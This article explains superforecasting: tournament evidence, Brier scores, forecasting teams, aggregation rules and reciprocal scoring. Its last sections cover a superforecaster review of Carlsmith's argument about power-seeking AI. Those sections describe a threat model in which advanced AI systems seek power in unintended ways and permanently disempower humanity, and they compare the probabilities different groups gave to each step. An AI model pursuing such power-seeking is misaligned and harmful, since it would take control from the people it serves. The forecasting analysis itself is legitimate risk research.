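# Superforecaster teams and their commissioned forecasts about AI

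## Who superforecasters are and which teams forecast AI

Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate entrants in forecasting tournaments, where participants put probabilities on future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Most are generalists who forecast elections, wars, epidemics and oil prices, usually a few months ahead, without working professionally on any of them. Since 2022, funders, AI companies and researchers have been asking teams of superforecasters when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. The first question is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do, though each forecasting exercise uses its own definition. The worst case in the second question is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss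 of most of humanity's potential.

### The Good Judgment Project

The evidence that some people are reliably better than others at forecasting comes from a US intelligence research programme. Before that programme, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on world affairs and published the results in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part, and nobody publicly won or lost, so the study measured how well experts typically forecast rather than how well anyone could.

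In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a competition to find out how accurate forecasts could be. Five university-based teams entered. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. By the time the programme ended in 2015, it had drawn more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016).

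IARPA chose the questions, so the research teams could not pick easy ones. Examples in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) include whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011. Each question came with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event had happened. A "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, for example, meant at least 20 infected people and five casualties.

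The volunteers were not a cross-section of the public. Entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most entrants were American (76%) and male (83%), their average age was 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. On a short pattern-reasoning test they averaged 8.56 out of 12, against 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. They were paid 150 dollars for the first season and 250 for the second regardless of accuracy, for which the only reward was a place on the leaderboard. Claims in the project's publications about beating ordinary forecasters refer to these volunteers.

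### Brier scores and calibration

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25.

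Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. A forecaster who really believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.30 by rounding up to certainty. (The tournament papers add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every number and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The figures below are on the 0-to-1 scale unless marked otherwise.)

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 30% chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster gave 60% to five events, including the three that happened, and 0% to the other five. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.12, because the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. Good calibration is useful, but a forecaster can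 achieve it while knowing very little about the individual cases.

Neither measure helps much in judging forecasts of very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, a difference too small to notice in a season's average. Checking whether someone's 1% forecasts come true one time in a hundred requires several hundred such forecasts. This matters for questions about catastrophe, where forecasters may well disagree about whether the probability is 1% or 5%.

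### What the tournament established

After the first season the project took its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, and put them into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. Many observers expected them to fall back toward the average in the second season, as they would have if luck explained their success. They didn't. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared the groups at three points in the life of a question, using questions that stayed open for at least a month. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, the second-season averages were:

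| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, trained in probability | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In ordinary teams, trained in probability | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. Their average error was 46% lower than the untrained individuals' at the start and 73% lower at the end. It was about 38% lower in the first week than that of trained forecasters in ordinary teams, which is probably the fairer comparison, since superforecasters also worked in teams.

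These numbers are hard to read as a measure of individual talent because the top performers got elite teammates and a flattering title at the same time, and the study had no comparable group of top performers who continued as before. Tetlock and Mellers' group acknowledged the problem and proposed experiments on how well "supers" would have done without the label.

Some of the difference must be skill, though. In their 2015 study of 743 participants, which excluded the elite teams, Mellers and colleagues ranked people after the first 25 questions had closed and then followed the 100 best and the 100 worst. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years, whereas a gap caused by luck alone would have closed quickly. A later paper from the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*,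 reports that the elite group kept its accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the best forecasters as people who score highly on reasoning tests, know more about politics and are willing to look for evidence against their own views. The strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often someone updated a forecast. Superforecasters' fine distinctions were also useful, since rounding their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them measurably less accurate.

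The most often quoted margins are for the project as a whole, not superforecasters alone. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the other research teams by 40%. Those forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days. By the same account, statistical methods of combining forecasts added a boost of about 35%, and recruitment, training and teamwork added roughly 10% each. The comparison with rival teams also covers a short period. IARPA eliminated teams that missed its accuracy benchmarks, and only Good Judgment remained after two years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021).

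The well-known claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% has weak support. The Good Judgment Project did outperform a prediction market (a betting market whose prices serve as forecasts) in which analysts with access to classified information took part. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the margin at 25–30%. But Tim Oliver, who checked the underlying study in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the winning side pooled thousands of regular forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters, on 139 questions. The study did not directly compare superforecasters with analysts.

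The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, explains that the project gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. The analysts' market did neither. These adjustments likely account for some of the 30%, but nobody has worked out how much.

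### The teams

Good Judgment Inc, co-founded by Tetlock, is the project's commercial successor and holds "Superforecaster" as a trademark for its own pool. Its *Forecasting Services* page describes a network of nearly 200 professionals. The firm sells subscriptions to its running forecasts, answers to clients' custom questions, and training workshops. It recruits forecasters based on their tracked accuracy and continues to monitor them. The research on the original superforecasters appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but the firm's broader claims come from its own marketing, including that its people beat "all head-to-head competitors" and sometimes reach the right answer hundreds of days earlier than others. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the firm's track-record page also lists intelligence analysts among the groups its superforecasters outperform, a claim that needs the qualifications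 above.

Samotsvety is much smaller and started as a hobbyist team. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland began forecasting together on Foretell, a technology and security forecasting site that later became INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They then invited others with strong forecasting records. The group takes consulting requests and also publishes some forecasts on its own initiative.

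Samotsvety publishes its own record on a page called *Team achievements*, which mostly dates from 2022 to 2024, though the figures come from outside platforms. Some of them are relative scores, which compare a forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's on the same questions, and negative is better. According to the page, the team came first on Foretell in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up. It won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the second team and −0.267 for the platform's paid "Pro Forecasters". The 2021 figure must be a total over many questions, since no average could fall below −2 even on the tournament's doubled scale, so it depends on how many questions the team answered as well as its accuracy.

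The individual records are easier to interpret. Twelve of the sixteen people on the page list results from Good Judgment Open, the firm's public forecasting site, and their Brier scores there are 18% to 37% lower than the median. These are very good results, but the group invited people partly because of them. Samotsvety also has AI specialists as well as generalists. Lifland works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and another member was a doctoral student in machine learning who took part mainly in AI questions.

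The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting is a British nonprofit that Michael Story founded in 2022. Its panel mixes Good Judgment superforecasters with finance professionals, according to UnHerd, which has published its forecasts. The centre's London Tech Week exhibitor page, *Swift Centre*, also lists former diplomats, military veterans and AI researchers. A July 2022 wiki entry, *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, records a $2 million grant from the philanthropic Future Fund, though that figure is in dispute. The centre earns most of its income from client work.

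One of those clients is Google DeepMind. Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* describes how the centre forecast the performance of future AI systems on tests that DeepMind had designed. DeepMind's staff could read the forecasters' reasoning and ask them questions while they worked, and the company included the results in a paper. The other cases involve an aerospace firm worried about a volatile region and a workshop for nuclear-risk specialists. The centre wrote the case studies itself, and they offer testimonials rather than the Brier scores a sceptical client would want. The records that individual panel members built up elsewhere are better evidence of accuracy.

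Two other organisations supply forecasters for AI questions. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, pays a group of Pro Forecasters, whom it picks from the top 2% of scores on the site. They must also have at least a year's experience and a history of explaining their reasoning. Philipp Schoenegger says in the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger* that very simple models make up at most half of a forecast and background research supplies the rest.

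The Forecasting Research Institute does research and is not a team for hire. Tetlock is its chief scientist, and it recruits superforecasters as participants in its studies, often alongside experts. The institute's *Advancing the science of forecasting* lists its interests as long-run questions and ways of handling questions that nobody can resolve. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts.

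These organisations share some of their people. Half of the sixteen forecasters on Samotsvety's page are also Good Judgment superforecasters. Two of them forecast for the Swift Centre, one was an analyst at Metaculus, and another worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. Agreement between two of these teams about AI is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between groups with no members, habits or reading in common.

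### How far ahead the records reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year. In the first two seasons of the IARPA tournament, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. Foretell's 2020 season lasted thirteen months and its 2021 season nine. This is partly because organisers can't identify good forecasters until they have outcomes to score. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone looking for top talent to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve in six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. This procedure selects for skill at short-range forecasting and may also select for long-range skill, but it doesn't test for that.

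Superforecasters are much less accurate when a question's deadline is further away, even within a span of a few months. In the table above, their average error in the first week of a question was more than three times their error in the last. Some of that difference comes from news arriving as the deadline approaches. For longer periods, the closest evidence from the same line of research is Tetlock's earlier study, in which experts forecast up to five years ahead and often struggled to beat chance. Those experts weren't superforecasters and had no training or teammates to help them, so their results don't settle how well superforecasters would do at that range. Many of the AI questions that clients have put to these teams since 2022 concern events several decades away.

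## How a team turns individual judgments into one forecast

A client who commissions a forecast usually gets one probability, which the team has combined from several people's estimates. Teams differ, but they typically agree on the question's wording, read about the topic, estimate alone, write down their reasons, discuss, revise, combine their estimates and deliver the result. Researchers have run randomised experiments to test the effects of discussion and of training forecasters beforehand. They have also compared ways of combining estimates on questions with known outcomes, but the other steps are based mostly on custom and common sense.

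### From the question to the revised estimates

A client's first version of a question is often too vague to score. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* describes how a question team helps the client word the question, and the superforecasters then work in teams to answer it.

When the research group Epoch asked for a forecast of AGI, Samotsvety (2023) adapted a definition from Metaculus that relies on an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from people. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of its human competitors, who are in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. Samotsvety told its forecasters to read this "in spirit", because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become economically valuable. This instruction avoids edge cases, but it also means the eight forecasters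 may be answering slightly different questions.

Most of the group had read the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though some only skimmed it or watched a presentation. They discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Forecasters also look for a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. AGI has never happened, so some of Samotsvety's forecasters gave weight to Laplace's law, a rule for events without precedent. If *n* years have passed without the event, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next *m* years at *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, the rule would have given 7/75 in early 2023, or about 9% by 2030. (A later starting year would give a higher figure.)

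Each forecaster should write down a number before seeing anyone else's. High and low guesses partly cancel out if people's errors are unrelated, but not if everyone copies the first confident speaker. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) tested a procedure in which participants investigate, estimate, discuss, and then make a second private, anonymous estimate. The procedure performed well on geopolitical questions, but the result doesn't show which step was responsible.

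Written reasons let teammates and clients check the evidence behind a forecast. The evidence that writing them improves accuracy is only correlational. In the IARPA tournament, team members who posted more comments were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but keen forecasters may both comment more and forecast better. Teams don't always publish their reasons. Samotsvety released its 2022 AI forecasts without reasons because the forecasters were short of time.

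The evidence for discussion is much stronger. In the tournament's first season, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25. Among volunteers with probability training, the average Brier score in the last week of a question was 0.145 for people working alone, 0.115 for those who saw others' forecasts and 0.095 for those in teams. The training, which took about 45 minutes and covered base rates and averaging existing estimates, also improved accuracy. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (2019) likewise found that teams beat individuals and that cooperative teams did better than uncooperative ones.

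These findings are now disputed. Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the tournament data in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024). Participants had chosen which questions to answer and when, so someone could score well by picking easy questions and answering late. Once the reanalysis adjusted for such differences, the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or reversed. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of forecasting skill. She proposes a joint experiment with everyone answering the same questions in the same period.

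Hauenstein's objection matters more for commissioned AI forecasts than for the tournament. The client picks the questions and everyone answers at about the same time, so any advantage that teams gained in the tournament by choosing which questions to answer and when wouldn't carry over.

Separate evidence suggests that discussion can help when everyone faces the same question. *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 groups of four estimated quantities such as the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. The groups' agreed answers had an average standardised error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first guesses. In a second experiment with 60 groups, those told to break the problem into parts did better than those told to combine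 their initial numbers. A third experiment found that breaking the problem into parts worked better in groups than for people alone. But these quantities had known answers, and questions about AGI are harder to divide into parts that anyone can check.

Discussion can also make a group more confident without making it more accurate. Research by Barbara Mellers and Ike Silver, who spoke about this problem with Knowledge at Wharton, suggests that discussion works best in groups whose members' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

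Forecasters then revise their numbers, preferably in private so that nobody has to defend an earlier position. A one-off commission gives them little chance to keep updating as news comes in, a habit that was associated with accuracy in the IARPA tournament.

### Combining the estimates

The team now has a list of probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, and needs a rule for turning them into one aggregate:

- **Mean:** (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
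- **Median:** the middle value after sorting, or halfway between the middle two if n is even.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** convert each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p). Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). Then convert back with P = O / (1 + O).
- **Trimming:** drop the k highest and k lowest forecasts, then apply one of the other rules to the remaining n − 2k.

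Averaging the logarithms of the odds is an easier way to calculate their geometric mean. Here it is for the eight forecasts of AGI by 2030 that Samotsvety published in January 2023:

| Forecast | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Natural log of odds | −0.45 | −0.94 | −1.05 | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.71 | −1.39 | −1.21 |

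The logarithms average about −0.85. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of about 0.43, which convert to a probability of 0.43 / 1.43 = 0.30. The plain mean is 2.44 / 8 = 0.305, which Samotsvety published as 0.31. The median is also 0.305, and trimming the highest and lowest forecasts before taking the geometric mean of odds gives 0.304. The forecasts are so close together that the choice of rule hardly changes the result.

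It matters a great deal when one person disagrees sharply with the rest. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 90%:

| Rule | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, trimmed by one at each end | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% |
| Mean | 19.6% |

The same five opinions can yield answers that differ by a factor of almost ten, depending on how they are combined. Such a case is realistic, since individual answers to one of Samotsvety's 2022 questions about AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest.

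If a piece of news should double everyone's odds, it also doubles the geometric mean of those odds, so the team gets the same combined forecast whether it pools before or after hearing the news. Averaging probabilities doesn't have this advantage.

But the mean is sometimes the right rule. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 5.5%, the plain mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to forecasts near zero. Four forecasts of 10% and one of 0.001% combine to 1.7%, and a single forecast of exactly zero would make the aggregate zero regardless of the other forecasts.

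On short-range questions, the geometric mean of odds has performed modestly better than the mean or median. It had better Brier scores in data from about 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions. On roughly 850 resolved Metaculus questions, it scored 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the method of combining them, and lowered the score to about 0.117.

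Some teams then "extremise" the aggregate by raising the combined odds to a power greater than one. The usual justification is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Extremising made little difference to Brier scores on the Metaculus questions, but a power of 2.5 would have cut Samotsvety's 30% to 11%. It is harder to justify for a team whose members have read the same report and discussed it for weeks, since they no longer hold separate evidence.

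Clients may also receive a range with the forecast. Samotsvety gave a 95% interval of 16% to 45% for AGI by 2030, calculated from the standard deviation of its eight forecasts. That interval describes how much the forecasters disagreed. It would be narrow if all eight made the same mistake, so it shouldn't be read as a margin of error around the true probability.

### Paying for accuracy on questions about the distant future

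Prizes and leaderboards give forecasters a reason to work hard and report what they really believe, if someone later checks the answers. For a question about 2100, nobody can do that in time to reward them. A flat fee doesn't solve the problem because a careless answer earns as much as a careful one.

A delayed prize for forecasting a catastrophe can be worse than no prize. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of a firm that asks someone to forecast its own bankruptcy and promises to pay for accuracy at the end of the quarter. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the forecaster does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever the real risk. A prize for accurately forecasting human extinction has the same flaw.

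*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends supplementing ordinary scores with measures of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. Its main proposal is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out in detail. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea in terms of a natural meeting point: if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the best guess about their answer is the most accurate answer. The Forecasting Research Institute used the method for long-run questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

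Forecasters can also converge on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all lazily answer zero, all give 100 million after a quick search, or all give 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. But if one forecaster always does the serious work, and the other two know this and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing the work themselves. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with strong records.

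To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The Brier group could win prizes for a good Brier score, the reciprocal group could win them for coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the lottery group entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. The main measure compares each person's central estimate with the outcome, and lower scores are better. The typical scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the lottery group (−0.32).

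So the incentive worked about as well as paying for real accuracy, at least over a few weeks. But as Lehmann points out, the experiment didn't have two comparable groups predict each other, which is the central feature of the method. The online participants were predicting superforecasters, whose answers they may have seen as a close substitute for the truth. Superforecasters have less reason to defer to other superforecasters when predicting their answers.

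The same paper's second study is closer to how researchers would use the method on AI. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths with and without various policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their agreement was much stronger than their accuracy. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the actual number was almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September.

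This result illustrates the main objection to reciprocal scoring: it rewards agreement. Lehmann describes people rewarded for labelling a picture the same way as a stranger. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by writing "lynx", since the stranger probably won't know the species. Similarly, a forecaster with unusual evidence about AI may do better to ignore it. After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted that they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, though they estimated the average difference at only about 15%.

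The reply is that predicting a skilled group's median is different from predicting one stranger's forecast. A median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts behind it, so a forecaster trying to predict it has good reason to look for the truth. Private evidence also matters less in large groups. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, compared with 28% for a team of 12. They also suggest anonymous teams to prevent collusion, and prizes for well-argued reasons to discourage laziness.

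None of this helps much if the whole group is biased in the same direction. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is plausible for elections, but on AI, a superforecaster who thinks the others underestimate the risk will earn more by reporting the others' estimate rather than their own.

Forecasts of unlikely events are the hardest to reward by scoring them against outcomes. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved their accuracy on such events about as much as Brier scoring did. But after reviewing more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business, because few studies have tested them and participants often can't follow how their answers affect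 their pay.

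## Good Judgment's review of the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk

In August 2022 Good Judgment Inc asked 21 of its superforecasters to read Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Samotsvety's members had discussed, and to estimate the probability of each step in its argument. Clients usually ask forecasters only how likely an event is. Because these forecasters assessed each step, their answers show which steps they doubted as well as how worried they were overall.

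The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project while it was seeking outside criticism of its views on AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) explained that better answers could change how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose analysis moved the fund's probabilities far enough, and planned to have superforecasters picked by Good Judgment check the fund's verdicts. They conceded that superforecasters had proven themselves only on shorter-term events, but valued them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

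FTX then collapsed, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy took over the funding. It says its contract with Good Judgment was worth $231,000, which covered the review and some extra forecasts about AGI. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, so it was paying outsiders to assess its own employee's report. There is little sign that this swayed the forecasters, whose overall estimate was well below Carlsmith's.

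### The six premises and the survey

Carlsmith wanted to state a complete argument for catastrophe and give every premise a probability. He relied less than some earlier writers on sudden leaps in AI ability or on one actor coming to dominate the world. He is concerned about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. These systems can make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. They also have "advanced capability", which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) explains as beating the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, political strategy, engineering and persuasion. Carlsmith calls such systems APS systems, short for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness.

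The premises all concern the years up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

- **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
- **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build them.
- **Alignment Difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive enough to use.
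- **High-Impact Failures:** some of the systems in use seek power in unintended and very harmful ways, for example causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
- **Disempowerment:** this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Forecasters can easily forget the conditions when answering. Their probability for Disempowerment is supposed to be the chance of a takeover in a world where AI systems have already done enormous damage while seeking power, so it should be much higher than the chance of a takeover as things stand today.

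The superforecasters' survey closely followed one that Carlsmith had given to earlier reviewers of his report. *Alignment report reviewer questions* told reviewers that they only needed to give a loose sense of how likely each imprecisely worded claim seemed. The IARPA tournament had strict resolution criteria, whereas even in 2070 people might disagree about whether safe systems had been "much harder" to build than unsafe ones.

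Ten of the 21 superforecasters described themselves as AI experts. Working alone, each of the 21 gave probabilities and wrote a review. Seventeen agreed to publish their reviews, and the four who declined were all AI experts. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their numbers, and 12 more superforecasters joined them. This stage ended in October 2022. Good Judgment reopened the questions in spring 2023, and its headline figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May.

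### The panel's numbers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the panel's medians beside the probabilities from his original report. Multiplying down each column gives the chance that all the premises up to that point are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith | All true so far | Panel, May 2023 | All true so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
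| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The panel was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, that people would want to build them, and that safe ones would be harder to build than unsafe ones. Its combined probability for these three premises is twice his.

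The panel's and Carlsmith's estimates are still close after High-Impact Failures. The panel's medians imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with 14% for Carlsmith. That is surprisingly high for a group that people often cite as unworried about AI.

Almost all of the disagreement is about Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Carlsmith's final figure is about 25 times the panel's. The panel's lower estimate for Disempowerment accounts for a factor of eight, and its lower estimate for Catastrophe accounts for a further factor of 2.4. If the panel had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for Catastrophe, its final figure would still be only 0.5%.

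### Why the panel's total was 1% and not 0.2%

The panel also gave a probability for the whole argument, with a median of 1%. People usually compare this figure with Carlsmith's 5%, but it's about five times the product of the panel's own medians. Rounding may explain some of the gap, because every published figure for May 2023 is a whole percentage, so a median of 0.6% might appear as 1%. There are two other possible explanations.

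One is arithmetic. A median hides which forecaster gave which answer, so multiplying medians can produce a number that few people in the group believe. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises:

| | Premise A | Premise B | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecaster 2 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The product of the two medians is 1%, but the median of the three products is 10%. Multiplying the medians can also give too high a figure. If the three forecasters had answered 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the product of the medians would be 25% and the median of the products would be 9%.

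The order of multiplying and taking medians can make a large difference to the overall estimate. For the forecasts that the superforecasters made on their own in 2022, multiplying the medians for the six premises gives 0.9%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers first, and then taking the median of those products, gives about 0.14% for the 20 forecasters who gave a number for every premise or nearly every premise.

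Multiplying the medians therefore made the group look about six times more worried than its typical member. By May 2023 the product was lower than the stated total, at 0.2% compared with 1%. The public spreadsheet gives only medians for May, so readers can't tell from it how much of that gap comes from multiplying medians.

The other explanation is psychological. Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's warn of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which splitting an event into many steps pushes the estimate too low. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, but six at 50% each multiply to under 2%, so more caution at each step greatly lowers the total. Forecasters may also forget to assume that earlier premises are true when judging later ones, or may avoid numbers close to 100% even when warranted. Good Judgment's survey also asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the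 probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

Most of the solo forecasts show no such difference. About two thirds of the 18 people who gave a single number for the total reported the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding. But two AI experts gave totals far above their products. One gave 5% when the product was 0.007%, and the other gave 15% when it was 0.4%. A third forecaster, who wasn't an AI expert, answered "20% or around 0%".

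These cases fit the fallacy, but they don't prove that the higher numbers are right. Splitting a prediction into steps can also correct a mistake, since people often find a detailed story more convincing than they should. The 1% is the better summary of what the panel believed because it was their direct answer to the question. However, the difference between 1% and 0.2% is too small to rely on, since superforecasters' records on short-range questions are barely enough to distinguish 1% from 5%.

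Between the solo round and May 2023, the panel's median for Timelines rose from 67.5% to 80%, while Disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5% and Catastrophe from 76.5% to 40%. Yet the median total rose from 0.3% to 1%. Discussion may have caused these changes, but 12 people had also joined the panel and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. The published numbers don't separate these influences.

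### AI experts, other superforecasters and earlier reviewers

Twelve people, most of them philosophers or researchers concerned with AI risk, reviewed Carlsmith's report before the superforecasters did. The table compares their median answers with those of the superforecasters working alone. It leaves out blanks and answers that weren't a single number.

| Premise | Superforecasters, AI experts | Other superforecasters | Earlier reviewers |
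|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 40% | 57.5% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 40% | 64% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% | 57% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% | 90% |
| Stated total | 0.15% | 0.35% | 2.75% |

Superforecasters who described themselves as AI experts gave overall estimates about as low as those of the other superforecasters, although for different reasons. They thought alignment would be harder, but they were much less inclined to expect a trillion-dollar failure or to call permanent disempowerment a catastrophe. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so one or two different recruits could have changed these medians considerably.

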